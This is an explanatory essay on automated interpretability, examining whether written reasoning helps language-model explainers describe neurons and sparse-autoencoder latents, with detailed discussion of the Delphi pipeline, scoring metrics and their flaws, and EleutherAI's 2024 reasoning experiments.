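# Does reasoning before answering make language models better at describing neurons and latents?

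## What an explainer model is asked to do

In automated interpretability, one language model (the explainer) describes in plain words what the parts inside another (the subject model) respond to. The simplest part to ask about is a neuron. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token every neuron computes one number, its activation. If a neuron's activation is high on the names of months and close to zero everywhere else, a researcher can label it "months".

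Most neurons are active in largely unrelated contexts. The common explanation, summarised in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), is that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and each neuron helps represent a great many of them.

To pull the concepts apart, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the subject model's activations. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, set out the usual form. An encoder takes the vector x of activations at one token and turns it into a much longer list of numbers, f(x), nearly all of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds x as well as it can by adding up one fixed direction for each non-zero number, scaled by that number. Training minimises

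‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector, ‖f(x)‖₀ counts the non-zero numbers, and λ sets how much each of them costs. Each position in the long list is a latent. Many papers call it a "feature", but Lieberum and colleagues keep that word for the concepts that the subject model supposedly represents, and the two need not match. Researchers describe neurons and latents in the same way, so "unit" serves for either.

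Explainer models have a great many units to describe. GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in all. Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on a single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which first appeared in 2024. Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers every layer of five models, and some of its SAEs have a million latents each. At five minutes per unit, one person would need about thirteen working years to describe the neurons in GPT-2 XL and well over a thousand to describe the latents in the first Gemma Scope.

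### Where the method comes from

In May 2023, OpenAI's interpretability team had GPT-4 write a short description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*). *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. OpenAI's team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2, found the five on which a given neuron reached its highest activations, and gave GPT-4 a list of their tokens and activations. GPT-4 then had to predict the neuron's activations on other text from the description alone. Most descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match, but said that most of those neurons were not very interesting.

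Lee and colleagues point out that the list format takes about four times as many tokens as the text itself, and that a person would struggle to read prose with a number after every word. They instead showed the whole excerpt and marked the active tokens. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used a similar layout in the open-source pipeline it released in July 2024. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) described the developed version that autumn. The software is now called Delphi. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, call it the current standard for labelling latents, and most of the measurements that are relevant to written reasoning come from it or its predecessor.

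### The pipeline on one latent

EleutherAI's prompt includes a small worked example to show the explainer how to do the task. The latent in the example is active on idioms.

The first step is to find out where. Paulo and colleagues run the subject model over 10 million tokens of text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and record the activation of every latent at every token. For an idiom latent nearly all of those numbers are zero. From the places where they are not, the software picks 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each. It puts the active tokens between double angle brackets and lists their activations after the excerpt. The worked example has three excerpts, shorter than real ones, which look like this with bold type in place of the brackets:

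| Excerpt | Activations |
|---|---|
| and he was **over the moon** to find | over 5, the 6, moon 9 |
| we'll be laughing **till the cows come home**! Pro | till 5, the 5, cows 8, come 8, home 8 |
| thought Scotland was boring, but really there's more **than meets the eye**! I'd | than 5, meets 7, the 6, eye 8 |

The explainer receives the excerpts and a set of instructions. EleutherAI's instructions describe it as a "meticulous AI researcher" looking for patterns in language. It has to summarise briefly what the excerpts have in common, give one interpretation instead of a list, avoid mentioning the brackets, and put the result on the last line. The sample answer for the three idioms is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

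The explainer's one-sentence description is a guess, and the last step tests it on text the explainer has not read. According to its documentation, EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, Delphi keeps separate sets of excerpts for writing descriptions and testing them. Another language model, the scorer, receives the description and a shuffled batch of new excerpts, and has to identify the ones that activate the latent. To compare ways of writing descriptions, Paulo and colleagues use 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts for each latent. If the scorer does no better than chance, the description gave it no useful information.

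The method has changed little since. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) gives GPT-5 the 15 texts with the highest activations for each latent and asks what they have in common. The prompt in *ADAG* (2026) opens with nearly the same "meticulous AI researcher" line, but adds a useful warning that the subject model reads from left to right, so an activation cannot depend on anything after its token, and the description should reflect that.

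### Prices, and where more effort could go

Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing descriptions for a million latents would cost $200 in their setup, with Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer. By their figures, having the same model judge whether 100 whole excerpts fit each description would cost $5,880 per million latents, about thirty times as much. There is therefore room to spend more on writing before it becomes the main expense, though small increases add up over a million latents. A description took about 30 tokens of output in EleutherAI's 2024 runs, and a few hundred words of reasoning before it would multiply the output for every latent by ten or more.

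Besides written reasoning, researchers can spend money on showing the explainer more excerpts or better-chosen ones, which lengthens the prompt but not the output. They can also replace Llama with a larger or newer model. Another option is to have the same model write many descriptions of one latent and keep the one that scores highest. Researchers can then train a new explainer on the highest-scoring descriptions. The most expensive option is to let the explainer run experiments, in which it writes texts, runs the subject model on them, and revises its description based on the activations. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents a system of this kind that tests competing hypotheses against each other. Parkhamchuk and Payne paid between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent for theirs, about 2,000 to 8,000 times the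 price of an EleutherAI description.

These options differ in whether they add evidence about the unit. Written reasoning and a larger model both apply more computation to the same excerpts, whereas more excerpts and experiments give the explainer new facts. Picking the best of many descriptions tells the explainer nothing new, but it does use new evidence, because the choice depends on how the descriptions score on fresh text. An improvement from one option therefore doesn't give much reason to expect an improvement from another.

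### Asking for reasoning and training for it

"Reasoning" here covers two different things. In the older sense, a user prompts an ordinary language model to think step by step, and the model writes intermediate text, its chain of thought, before the answer. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* traces this technique to a May 2022 paper.

EleutherAI's reasoning prompt, from Paulo and colleagues, adds three stages to the ordinary instructions. The explainer first lists up to five of the marked words and looks for a pattern in them. It then writes down what the excerpts share more generally, including anything about the words around the marked ones. Last, it forms a hypothesis and states the description. The first version, from July 2024, also had a stage for the tokens that the latent makes more likely to come next. The prompt includes a worked example of this reasoning,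 about the idiom latent, for the explainer to imitate.

The specimen begins with the observations that the marked tokens all belong to common idioms and that an exclamation mark follows some of them. The second observation is true but cannot explain the latent's activity, for the reason given in the ADAG prompt: the exclamation mark comes after the tokens on which the latent is active. The specimen then contains a second check of the excerpts for anything missed. This check turns up positive sentiment, which goes directly into the description.

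The newer kind of reasoning comes from training, and models trained this way are called reasoning models. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on its own chain of thought. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. o1 was therefore trained to reason in a way that Llama 3.1 70B, following a three-stage prompt, was not, and it doesn't need a prompt to set out the stages.

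A result for Llama with a reasoning prompt is therefore weak evidence about how a reasoning model would do on the same excerpts. The prompted model may fail because the steps in the prompt are bad, or because it copies the prompt's example too closely. But a reasoning model's record on other tasks isn't strong evidence about latents either. OpenAI introduced o1 with results in competitive programming, mathematics and science, where questions normally have a right answer that someone can check, whereas nobody knows the right description of most latents.

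### Why the answer is not obvious

Describing a unit seems to call for reasoning. The explainer must find a rule that fits forty excerpts, which have marked tokens and activations of different strengths. Suppose its first rule fits thirty-five. If it writes that rule down, it can go through the other five, see what they have in common and revise the rule. A model that answers immediately must do any checking before it writes the first word of the description.

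A rule can fit every excerpt and still be wrong about the unit. In the earlier example, all three idioms occur in text with positive sentiment, but the excerpts don't show whether the sentiment matters. An excerpt with an idiom in an obituary would settle this, or at least help a lot, but none of the three is from an obituary. Thinking more about the same excerpts can't supply that evidence. At best, it could lead the explainer to notice that the question is open and leave the sentiment out of its description.

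EleutherAI gives another example, a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A description that mentions only "stop" is too broad, and one that mentions only "stop" after "don't" is too narrow. The narrow description would still fit the explainer's excerpts if they all happened to contain "don't". In the earlier project by Bills and colleagues, Leo Gao found a "don't stop" neuron and was also the first to notice that the descriptions were overly broad.

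The choice of excerpts can make the task harder. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that a latent's strongest activations often suggest a coherent pattern, while the weaker ones, more than 98 percent of the total, look different and much noisier. Some latents are rarely or never active in the sample. Paulo and colleagues report that in one SAE with 131,000 latents per layer, 30 percent were active no more than 200 times in the 10 million tokens and 15 percent were never active. This is partly due to the text they used, since the share that were never active fell to 1 percent on text closer to the SAE's training data. A window of 32 tokens is also too short for a latent that depends on something a page earlier, and Paulo and colleagues leave such latents for future work.

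Excerpts may also be the wrong kind of evidence. OpenAI warned in 2023 that its descriptions only capture a correlation between text and activation, so even a high-scoring description could fail badly on unfamiliar text. Some latents are easier to describe by their effect on the subject model's output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues describe one that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but they could not find a simple description of the text that activates it. An explainer given only excerpts would have to infer the latent's effect from contexts in which such a word was likely to come next, whether or not one did.

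## How a description is scored

Nobody knows the right description of most latents, so researchers grade a description by how well a scorer can predict the latent's behaviour from it. Scoring methods differ in what the scorer predicts and on which text, and these two choices determine which mistakes lower the score.

### Predicting when the unit is active

Simulation, which Bills and colleagues used on GPT-2's neurons, is the oldest of these scores and the most demanding, because the scorer has to predict an activation for every token. If aᵢ is the true activation at token i and sᵢ the predicted one, the score is the Pearson correlation between them:

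r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

where ā and s̄ are the averages. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the truth, and about 0 if they are unrelated to it. Researchers usually compute it on a "top-and-random" sample, which mixes the top examples with random text. By the figures of Paulo and colleagues, simulation costs $36,000 per million latents with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, about six times as much as detection, and that is the cheap variant, which needs token probabilities that the providers of the best closed models don't give out.

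Paulo and colleagues argue that scoring can ignore how strongly a latent activates without losing much. A latent is at zero on almost all text, so predicting only when it is active, and using its average strength in those cases, would capture most of the variation. They therefore treat a description as a classifier that sorts text by whether the latent is active on it.

Detection, which Delphi uses to test its descriptions, is the most direct check on such a classifier. The scorer answers 1 or 0 for each excerpt, five at a time. The formula in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) is simply the share of right answers:

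accuracy = (1/M) Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ]

Here yₘ is 1 if the unit is active anywhere in excerpt m, ŷₘ is the scorer's answer, and the bracket equals 1 when the two agree. Paulo and colleagues rank the latent's activations by strength and take ten active excerpts from each tenth, so weak activations count as much as strong ones.

In fuzzing, each excerpt has some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the latent is active on those tokens. To make wrong examples, EleutherAI marked randomly chosen inactive tokens, about as many as the latent is usually active on.

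A description can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues found a latent whose description, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise the verb when it was marked, but the description is too vague about context for the scorer to identify which whole sentences the latent was active on. The description of another latent, which is active on web links that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to work out which parts of the link were active.

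The embedding score needs no language model to answer questions. A small network turns the description z and each excerpt into vectors, and the cosine similarity between them ranks the excerpts. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a random active excerpt x⁺ ranks above a random inactive one x⁻:

AUROC = P(cos(z, x⁺) > cos(z, x⁻))

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level. This method costs about $500 per million latents. Surprisal scoring also produces an AUROC, but it ranks excerpts by log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀). This difference measures how much the description z helps a language model predict the excerpt x, compared with the dummy description z₀, "Various unrelated sentences."

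### Writing new text and altering the unit

Generative accuracy reverses the task. A language model reads the description and writes n new texts that should activate the unit, and researchers run the subject model on them. If a(x) is the unit's highest activation in text x, the score is

G = (1/n) Σ 1[a(xᵢ) > 0]

EleutherAI had a model write ten texts from each of 300 descriptions of GPT-2 latents, and for a significant fraction of the descriptions, the texts did not activate the latent. EleutherAI suggests that the model may have written poor texts or that the descriptions may have left out context the latent needs. The SAE can also cause this. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a known defect called feature absorption, in which, for example, a latent for mathematics does not activate on a text about algebra because a more specific algebra latent is active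 instead. "Mathematics" would be a reasonable description of the broader latent but would still score lower.

All of these scores concern the text that activates a unit. Intervention scoring is about the unit's effect on what the subject model writes, which makes it the natural score for latents like the "reputation" one, whose input-based description scored only 0.6 on detection. The researchers let the subject model continue a prompt twice, once normally and once with the latent's activation altered. The scorer then reads each continuation and assigns a probability to the description z as a summary of what the passage contains an unusual amount of. The score is the average rise in log-probability:

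S = E[log p(z | altered text)] − E[log p(z | normal text)]

A strong enough alteration makes any latent easy to describe, because the model produces much the same output whatever the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare latents only under alterations of equal strength, measured by how far they shift the model's next-token probabilities (the KL divergence). Latents of a trained SAE scored higher than latents of a random one, and real descriptions scored higher than shuffled ones. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so latents that were harder to describe by their inputs were, on average, slightly easier to describe by their effects.

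### One latent, two sets of inactive text

Take the latent that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a detection test uses 50 active excerpts, 30 containing "don't stop" and 20 containing "won't stop", and 50 random inactive excerpts, one of which contains "stop". Suppose also that the scorer applies each description perfectly. In a harder test, all 50 inactive excerpts contain "stop", in phrases like "bus stop" and "stop at the shop".

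| Description | Accuracy with random inactive text | Accuracy with other uses of "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| the word "stop" | 99% | 50% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 80% | 80% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% |

The first description has perfect recall, meaning it covers all the text on which the latent is active, but poor precision, because it also covers a lot of text on which the latent is inactive. Testing on random excerpts hardly reveals this. In the harder test, half the excerpts are inactive and the same description gets all of them wrong, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance.

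Suppose an explainer first writes "the word stop", then reasons further about its excerpts and adds the right condition. With random inactive text, its score rises by one point. If it stops reasoning halfway and adds "after don't" instead, its score falls by 19 points. A score that uses random negatives (inactive excerpts chosen at random) therefore rises very little for the precision that extra reasoning might supply, but falls by the full amount when that precision is misplaced. Reasoning could make descriptions more precise even if it made no difference to this kind of score.

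Fuzzing doesn't fix this. In EleutherAI's first version, all 70 test excerpts activated the latent, with the marks in the wrong place on 20 of them, so the scorer would hardly ever see "stop" without "don't" or "won't" before it. EleutherAI points out that simulation has the same bias. A scorer could predict activation on every "stop" and still reach a high correlation. Generative accuracy instead favors descriptions that are too narrow. A model told to write texts with the word "stop" will often leave out "don't" and fail, but one told to write "stop" after "don't" will succeed every time, even though the description misses every "won't".

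Random negatives work badly in this example because "stop" is fairly rare. A broader description, like "verbs", fits almost any excerpt, so it scores badly even with random negatives. But rare cases like "stop" are more typical. Paulo and colleagues note that most latents are active on less than 0.1 percent of the text, so a random inactive excerpt is unlikely to contain the relevant token. The test then can't show whether the latent responds to the token everywhere or only in some contexts.

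### Chance, random latents and human ratings

As a baseline, Paulo and colleagues gave latents random descriptions, which had a median score of 0.51 on fuzzing, detection and the embedding score. They also ran the whole pipeline on an SAE with random weights, and its latents scored 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. On a trained Gemma 2 9B SAE with 131,000 latents per layer, the ordinary pipeline scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection.

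A description from that pipeline thus scores about 0.2 higher than one for a random latent, so an improvement of 0.01 is a twentieth of that difference. Scores vary by far more than 0.01 between latents, and the middle half of the detection scores ran from 0.63 to 0.85. Scores also depend heavily on the SAE. The same method reached 0.81 on fuzzing and 0.83 on detection with an SAE of 262,000 latents trained on Llama 3.1 8B. Two explainers can therefore be compared fairly only on the same latents.

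Simulation scores are on a different scale. Random descriptions scored −0.02 and ordinary ones 0.29, so 0.3 is a reasonable simulation score.

Paulo and colleagues also measured how far the scores agree with each other, on 800 descriptions, and with people, on 81. The people rated how well a description fitted an excerpt, on a four-point scale from unrelated to a full account of the active tokens. These are the rank correlations:

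| Score | With simulation | With detection | With human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | – | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.44 | – | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.32 |

Fuzzing and simulation scores agree because both mostly measure how well a description identifies the right tokens. Detection, surprisal and embedding scores depend more on how well it identifies the right kind of passage. Detection and simulation scores correlate at only 0.44, so a change to the explainer could raise one without changing the other.

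The ratings behind the human column have a weakness of their own, so the column is not a reliable ranking of the scores by quality. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that asking people whether a description fits strongly activating inputs measures only recall. The scale used by Paulo and colleagues comes close to asking this. A rater who sees "won't stop" with "stop" marked has little reason to object to the description "the word stop", even if it is too broad. Agreement with these ratings is therefore good evidence that fuzzing picks out relevant descriptions, but weak evidence that it picks out precise ones.

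### The scorer's own ability

A description's score also depends on which model does the scoring. Paulo and colleagues gave the same descriptions to three scorers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B scored them similarly on fuzzing (0.76 each) and detection (0.72 and 0.74), while Llama 3.1 8B gave 0.70 on both. On simulation, Claude's score was 0.33, the 70B model's 0.29 and the 8B model's 0.26. The 8B model's fuzzing and detection figures, including the quartiles, are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for the same model as explainer, which may be a copying error. There is still little doubt that the smaller scorer gives lower scores, because EleutherAI had already found in 2024 that scorer size changed the scores of identical descriptions. Scores from different scorers did correlate, so a weak scorer may still rank descriptions usefully.

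*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* gives a starker example, from a task that involves no description. Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed the scorer five excerpts with marked tokens. Four of them activated the same latent, and the scorer had to find the one that didn't. Random guessing is right 20 percent of the time. Paulo and Belrose got 65 percent when they did the task themselves, and Llama 3.1 8B got 27 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on individual latents correlated with the humans' at 0.84. The correlation for QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, was 0.78, so training in reasoning did not by itself make a scorer's accuracy more like a person's.

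Intruder detection also helps show whether a description scored badly because the explainer missed the pattern or because there was no pattern to find. In Paulo and Belrose's test, human accuracy was below 30 percent for about one latent in seven, and no explainer should be expected to do well on those, however long it reasons.

Swapping models can change results more than most improvements to the explainer do. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B each wrote descriptions for the other to score. On randomly chosen latents from Gemma 2 9B, the average AUROC was 0.83 when Qwen wrote and Mistral scored, and 0.78 when they switched roles. On the 100 GPT-2 latents whose removal did the most damage, it was 0.47 (worse than chance) when Qwen wrote and 0.67 (fairly informative) when Mistral wrote. The swap changes both roles at once, so these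 numbers don't show which model was responsible.

The scorer has to understand the extra condition in a precise description and apply it to each excerpt. If a weak scorer reads "stop after don't or won't" but accepts any "stop", the description gets no credit for the condition, even when the inactive excerpts are hard.

### Sanity checks on the scores

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring formulas for a general version of the problem with "stop". They start with a unit and a correct description, represented by labels on the texts the description fits. The missing-labels test deletes half the labels at random, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds as many wrong labels as there were correct ones, as if the description were too broad. A sound formula should give a lower score in both cases.

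The arithmetic is easy to follow for a unit that is active on a share p of all texts. After the extra labels, the description still covers every active text, but it also covers a share p/(1 − p) of the inactive ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on active and inactive text, falls from 1 to

1 − p / (2(1 − p))

which for p = 0.001 is 0.9995. Nobody would notice the difference. The usual alternative is the F1 score,

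F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the active texts that the description covers, FP the inactive texts it covers, and FN the active ones it misses. It ignores the great mass of inactive texts that the description rightly leaves out. With as many false positives as true ones, F1 falls to 2/3 however rare the unit is.

Balanced accuracy, AUROC and top-and-random correlation all failed the extra-labels test, even though top-and-random correlation is the customary form of simulation scoring. Ordinary correlation, F1, cosine similarity, intersection over union and the area under the precision–recall curve passed both tests. In another test, on units whose function was known in advance, ordinary correlation separated right descriptions from wrong ones better than any other formula, scoring 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for top-and-random correlation.

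Detection scored on equal numbers of active and random inactive excerpts measures balanced accuracy, so it has the same flaw. Changing the formula doesn't help if the sample stays the same. In the "stop" example, with one false positive among 50 random excerpts, the broad description still gets an F1 of 100/101, or 0.99. F1 is sensitive to breadth only if inactive text appears in its natural proportion or the calculation corrects for the difference. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) makes such a correction, reporting frequency-adjusted F1 for detection and fuzzing.

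Scoring with generated text has the opposite problem of favouring descriptions that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this happens because a batch of texts written from a description can never include everything the description fits. They advise against relying on generative scores alone, which seems right. Pairing one with detection would catch errors in both directions.

Other checks concern the latents themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs while keeping part of the network at or near its random starting values. GPT-4o mini wrote and scored the descriptions, using 50 active and 50 random inactive texts per latent. The average score was 0.90 for a fully trained SAE and 0.88 for one whose decoder directions had to stay close to random. These results are compatible with the 0.55 that Paulo and colleagues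 found for random latents, because their SAE was untrained, whereas here the rest of the network could learn. The similar scores of the two SAEs mean that a high score shows only that the description predicts when the latent is active. The latent may still correspond to nothing the subject model uses, and a fluent description can make that hard to notice.

For image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. Only its own matching scores and one other measure clearly distinguished the trained SAEs from these controls. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs. Two of its measures failed outright, and the rest varied more between repeated runs on the same SAE than researchers had assumed. That variation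 is reason enough to be somewhat suspicious of small differences in a score.

### Harder negatives

The obvious remedy is to choose inactive text that resembles the active text. EleutherAI tried this in 2024 using neighbouring latents, which have similar decoder directions. An excerpt that activates the neighbour but not the latent being described makes a good counterexample. In its first attempt, EleutherAI did not properly account for latents that are active together, and it left the results in an appendix.

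*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows how much such counterexamples matter. For random samples of 100 latents from SAEs on eight subject models, the average AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.83 when the inactive text was random, and between 0.64 and 0.71 when a similar latent was active on the inactive text. For Gemma 2 9B it fell from 0.83 to 0.68, losing about half of its apparent advantage over chance. The differences between subject models also shrank, so some models' descriptions probably looked better partly because their test text was easier.

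Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, search for inactive sentences by similarity to try to prove a description wrong. They report that existing descriptions tend to be too broad and that these harder sentences expose biases in existing methods. In response, they have the explainer revise its description step by step and write it in separate components.

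McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, starts from the observation that a description can be accurate and still fail to single out its latent. Among 722 latents that experts had labelled by hand, 82 percent shared their label with at least one other, and 101 had the label "plural nouns". Detection can't penalise this, because it never compares one latent with another. McCann proposes a discrimination score that does:

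D = (1/k) Σ P(J(t⁺) > J(t⁻))

The sum runs over the k latents most similar to the one being described. For each of them, t⁺ is a text that activates only the described latent, t⁻ is a text that activates only the similar one, and J is the scorer's estimate, based on the description, of whether the described latent is active. If a latent similar to the "stop" latent is active on "bus stop", the scorer gives both texts the same estimate from the description "the word stop" and gets only half of the comparisons right by guessing.

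McCann has not run the score on machine-written descriptions, and estimates that it takes about 32 times as much compute as detection. That estimate looks too high. With the suggested settings of eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the scorer makes 64 judgements per latent, while Paulo and colleagues use 200 excerpts for an ordinary detection score. The compute required therefore does little to justify the random negatives that Korznikov and colleagues and many others still use.

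Hard negatives can be unfair, however. Two latents may split a concept in a way that no short phrase captures, or one may absorb cases that belong to the other. A text that activates only the neighbouring latent may then fit a sensible description of the original, and the explainer loses points because of an arbitrary boundary between the SAE's latents.

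## Tests of writing out reasoning before the description

The direct evidence on written reasoning comes from two tests that EleutherAI published in 2024. In both, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model described latents with and without a reasoning prompt, and the reasoning made little difference to the scores. Whether this holds for reasoning in general depends on what the prompt had Llama write.

### The prompt and its demonstration

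The prompt has the explainer list up to five marked words, note what the excerpts share, and then form a hypothesis and write the final description in the same stage. Five words can come from at most five of the 40 excerpts, so the explainer never has to go through all of them in writing. It also doesn't have to test its hypothesis before writing the description. The main reason to expect reasoning to help is that it lets the explainer check its first hypothesis against every excerpt. Llama was free to do this unprompted, but nothing in the prompt showed it how.

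The prompt does contain a demonstration, in which Paulo and colleagues write out the reasoning they want for the three idiom excerpts. It starts with a list of marked phrases, which omits "till the cows come home", and a note that the surrounding tokens have "no interesting patterns". Step 1 repeats both points in full sentences, and Step 2 adds the exclamation marks. Step 3 is meant for the hypothesis but instead contains a remark that activations are highest for the more common idioms, in the first and third excerpts.

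That remark is wrong, so an explainer that copies this step is copying an invented pattern. The highest activation is 9 in the first excerpt and 8 in the other two, and the average over the marked tokens is highest in the second excerpt (6.8, compared with 6.7 and 6.5).

The demonstration ends with the check that adds positive sentiment to the description. This may teach the explainer to add conditions, since no matching step drops a condition when the excerpts can't show whether it matters. Paulo and colleagues did not test for this effect. It may be small, because the ordinary prompt gives the same description as its sample answer. Llama therefore saw the sentiment condition in both versions, though only the reasoning version showed how to arrive at it.

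Some evidence suggests that Llama closely imitated the form of the demonstration. In a transcript that EleutherAI published in July 2024, Llama 3 70B writes "No interesting patterns" about the tokens before the marked ones, and then that they "have nothing in common". The demonstration in the later paper has almost the same two phrases. The phrases may well have been true of that latent, but a model can produce stock phrases like these for any latent.

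### The first test, on GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B

In July 2024 EleutherAI tried several additions to the plain prompt, on latents from GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B. Reasoning was one. Another was to give the activation of each marked token. The third was to list the tokens that the latent makes the subject model more likely to write next, which researchers can estimate without running any text:

scores = W_U · d

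Here d is the latent's decoder direction, and W_U is the matrix that turns the subject model's final internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The latent promotes the tokens with the highest scores.

None of the additions significantly improved the scores for either subject model. EleutherAI says that models "tend to overthink and focus on extraneous information", and that this leads to vague descriptions. The post shows the results only as graphs, with no example of an overthought description and no count of vague ones. Two of the additions overlapped, because the reasoning prompt at the time also had a stage for promoted tokens.

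Vague descriptions were common without reasoning too. Paulo and colleagues did not use reasoning in their main experiments, yet one description they print from those experiments begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts" and adds that these often denote names or organisations and sometimes indicate presentations or resources. To show that reasoning makes descriptions vaguer, one would need to count the vague descriptions produced by prompts with and without it.

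This example does suggest how extra conditions could make a description vaguer instead of narrower. If an explainer notices positive sentiment in most excerpts and writes "often in positive contexts", a scorer can't use that condition to reject an excerpt, because "often" allows exceptions. The condition also distracts from the part of the description that matters.

The fuzzing half of the first test also had a serious fault. EleutherAI reports that the scorer "utterly fails" to recognise excerpts with the wrong tokens marked, even though the software chose those tokens at random. If reasoning had made descriptions more precise about which tokens activate the latent, fuzzing would probably not have shown it.

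In one case from the same post, a description improved partway through the reasoning. The latent came from Pythia, a family of small open models, and was active on a dense set of unrelated tokens, mostly function words and punctuation. Llama found nothing in its first steps. Then it reached the list of promoted tokens, which were all forms of "she" or "her", and revised its description to include female pronouns. EleutherAI gives the true description as "this feature promotes gendered pronouns". The improvement came mainly from this new evidence. EleutherAI did not publish a run in which Llama saw the same list and answered immediately, but a model would hardly need several steps of reasoning to see what ten forms of one pronoun have in common.

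Lee and colleagues found in 2023 that extra information in the prompt can lower the scores of explanations, though they did not test reasoning. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, a prompt with the plain text and a list of active tokens had an average simulation score of 0.212. Marking the active tokens in the text as well lowered the score to 0.207, and adding their activations lowered it to 0.197. With GPT-4, all the prompts scored between 0.168 and 0.175, with no significant differences overall. If the overthinking that EleutherAI saw had a similar cause, a stronger explainer might not overthink.

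### The second test, on Gemma 2 9B

Paulo and colleagues ran the comparison again that autumn, on a testbed of more than 500 latents from one of the Gemma 2 9B SAEs, and this time they published the scores. The stage for promoted tokens had gone from the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B was both explainer and scorer. These are the medians, with the range of the middle half of latents in brackets:

| Score | Standard prompt (with activations) | With reasoning | Without activations |
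|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.75 (0.65–0.86) |
| Detection | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.73 (0.61–0.85) | 0.73 (0.60–0.84) |
| Embedding | 0.68 (0.57–0.80) | 0.65 (0.55–0.75) | 0.68 (0.58–0.79) |

The paper describes these figures in two different ways. In the main text, Paulo and colleagues write that reasoning "does not significantly increase the quality of the explanations", and that they left it out of their main experiments because it took much more time and compute. In the appendix, they write that it "slightly increases the scores". Neither statement mentions the embedding score, which fell with reasoning and changed more than any other score.

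The two verdicts may come from different baselines. Reasoning raised none of the medians compared with the standard prompt. It raised fuzzing by 0.01 and left detection unchanged compared with the prompt without activations, which could be described as a slight increase. The right baseline depends on whether the reasoning prompt also listed activations, which the published table doesn't show. The demonstration's remark about activation values suggests that it did, but the appendix makes more sense if it did not. A later version of the paper has the same figures. The experiment scripts should show whether the prompt listed activations. EleutherAI says they are in "article_version", an older branch of the Delphi code.

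With either baseline, the fuzzing and detection differences are too small to mean much. For scores that are roughly normally distributed, the standard error of a median is about

SE ≈ 1.25 σ / √n, with σ ≈ (interquartile range) / 1.35

For the standard prompt's detection scores, with a range of 0.22 and 500 latents, this gives a standard error of 0.009. The difference between two such medians has a standard error of about 0.013 if the samples are independent, so a change of 0.01 could easily be due to chance. Other tables in the paper support this. For what appears to be the same standard setup, one lists a fuzzing median of 0.77 and another lists an embedding median of 0.67.

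The drop of 0.03 in the embedding score is harder to attribute to chance because it is more than twice its standard error, although the unrounded difference could be closer to 0.02. Random descriptions score 0.51 on this measure, so the median description lost about a sixth of its advantage over them when reasoning was added. The upper quartile fell more, from 0.80 to 0.75, than the lower quartile, which fell from 0.57 to 0.55.

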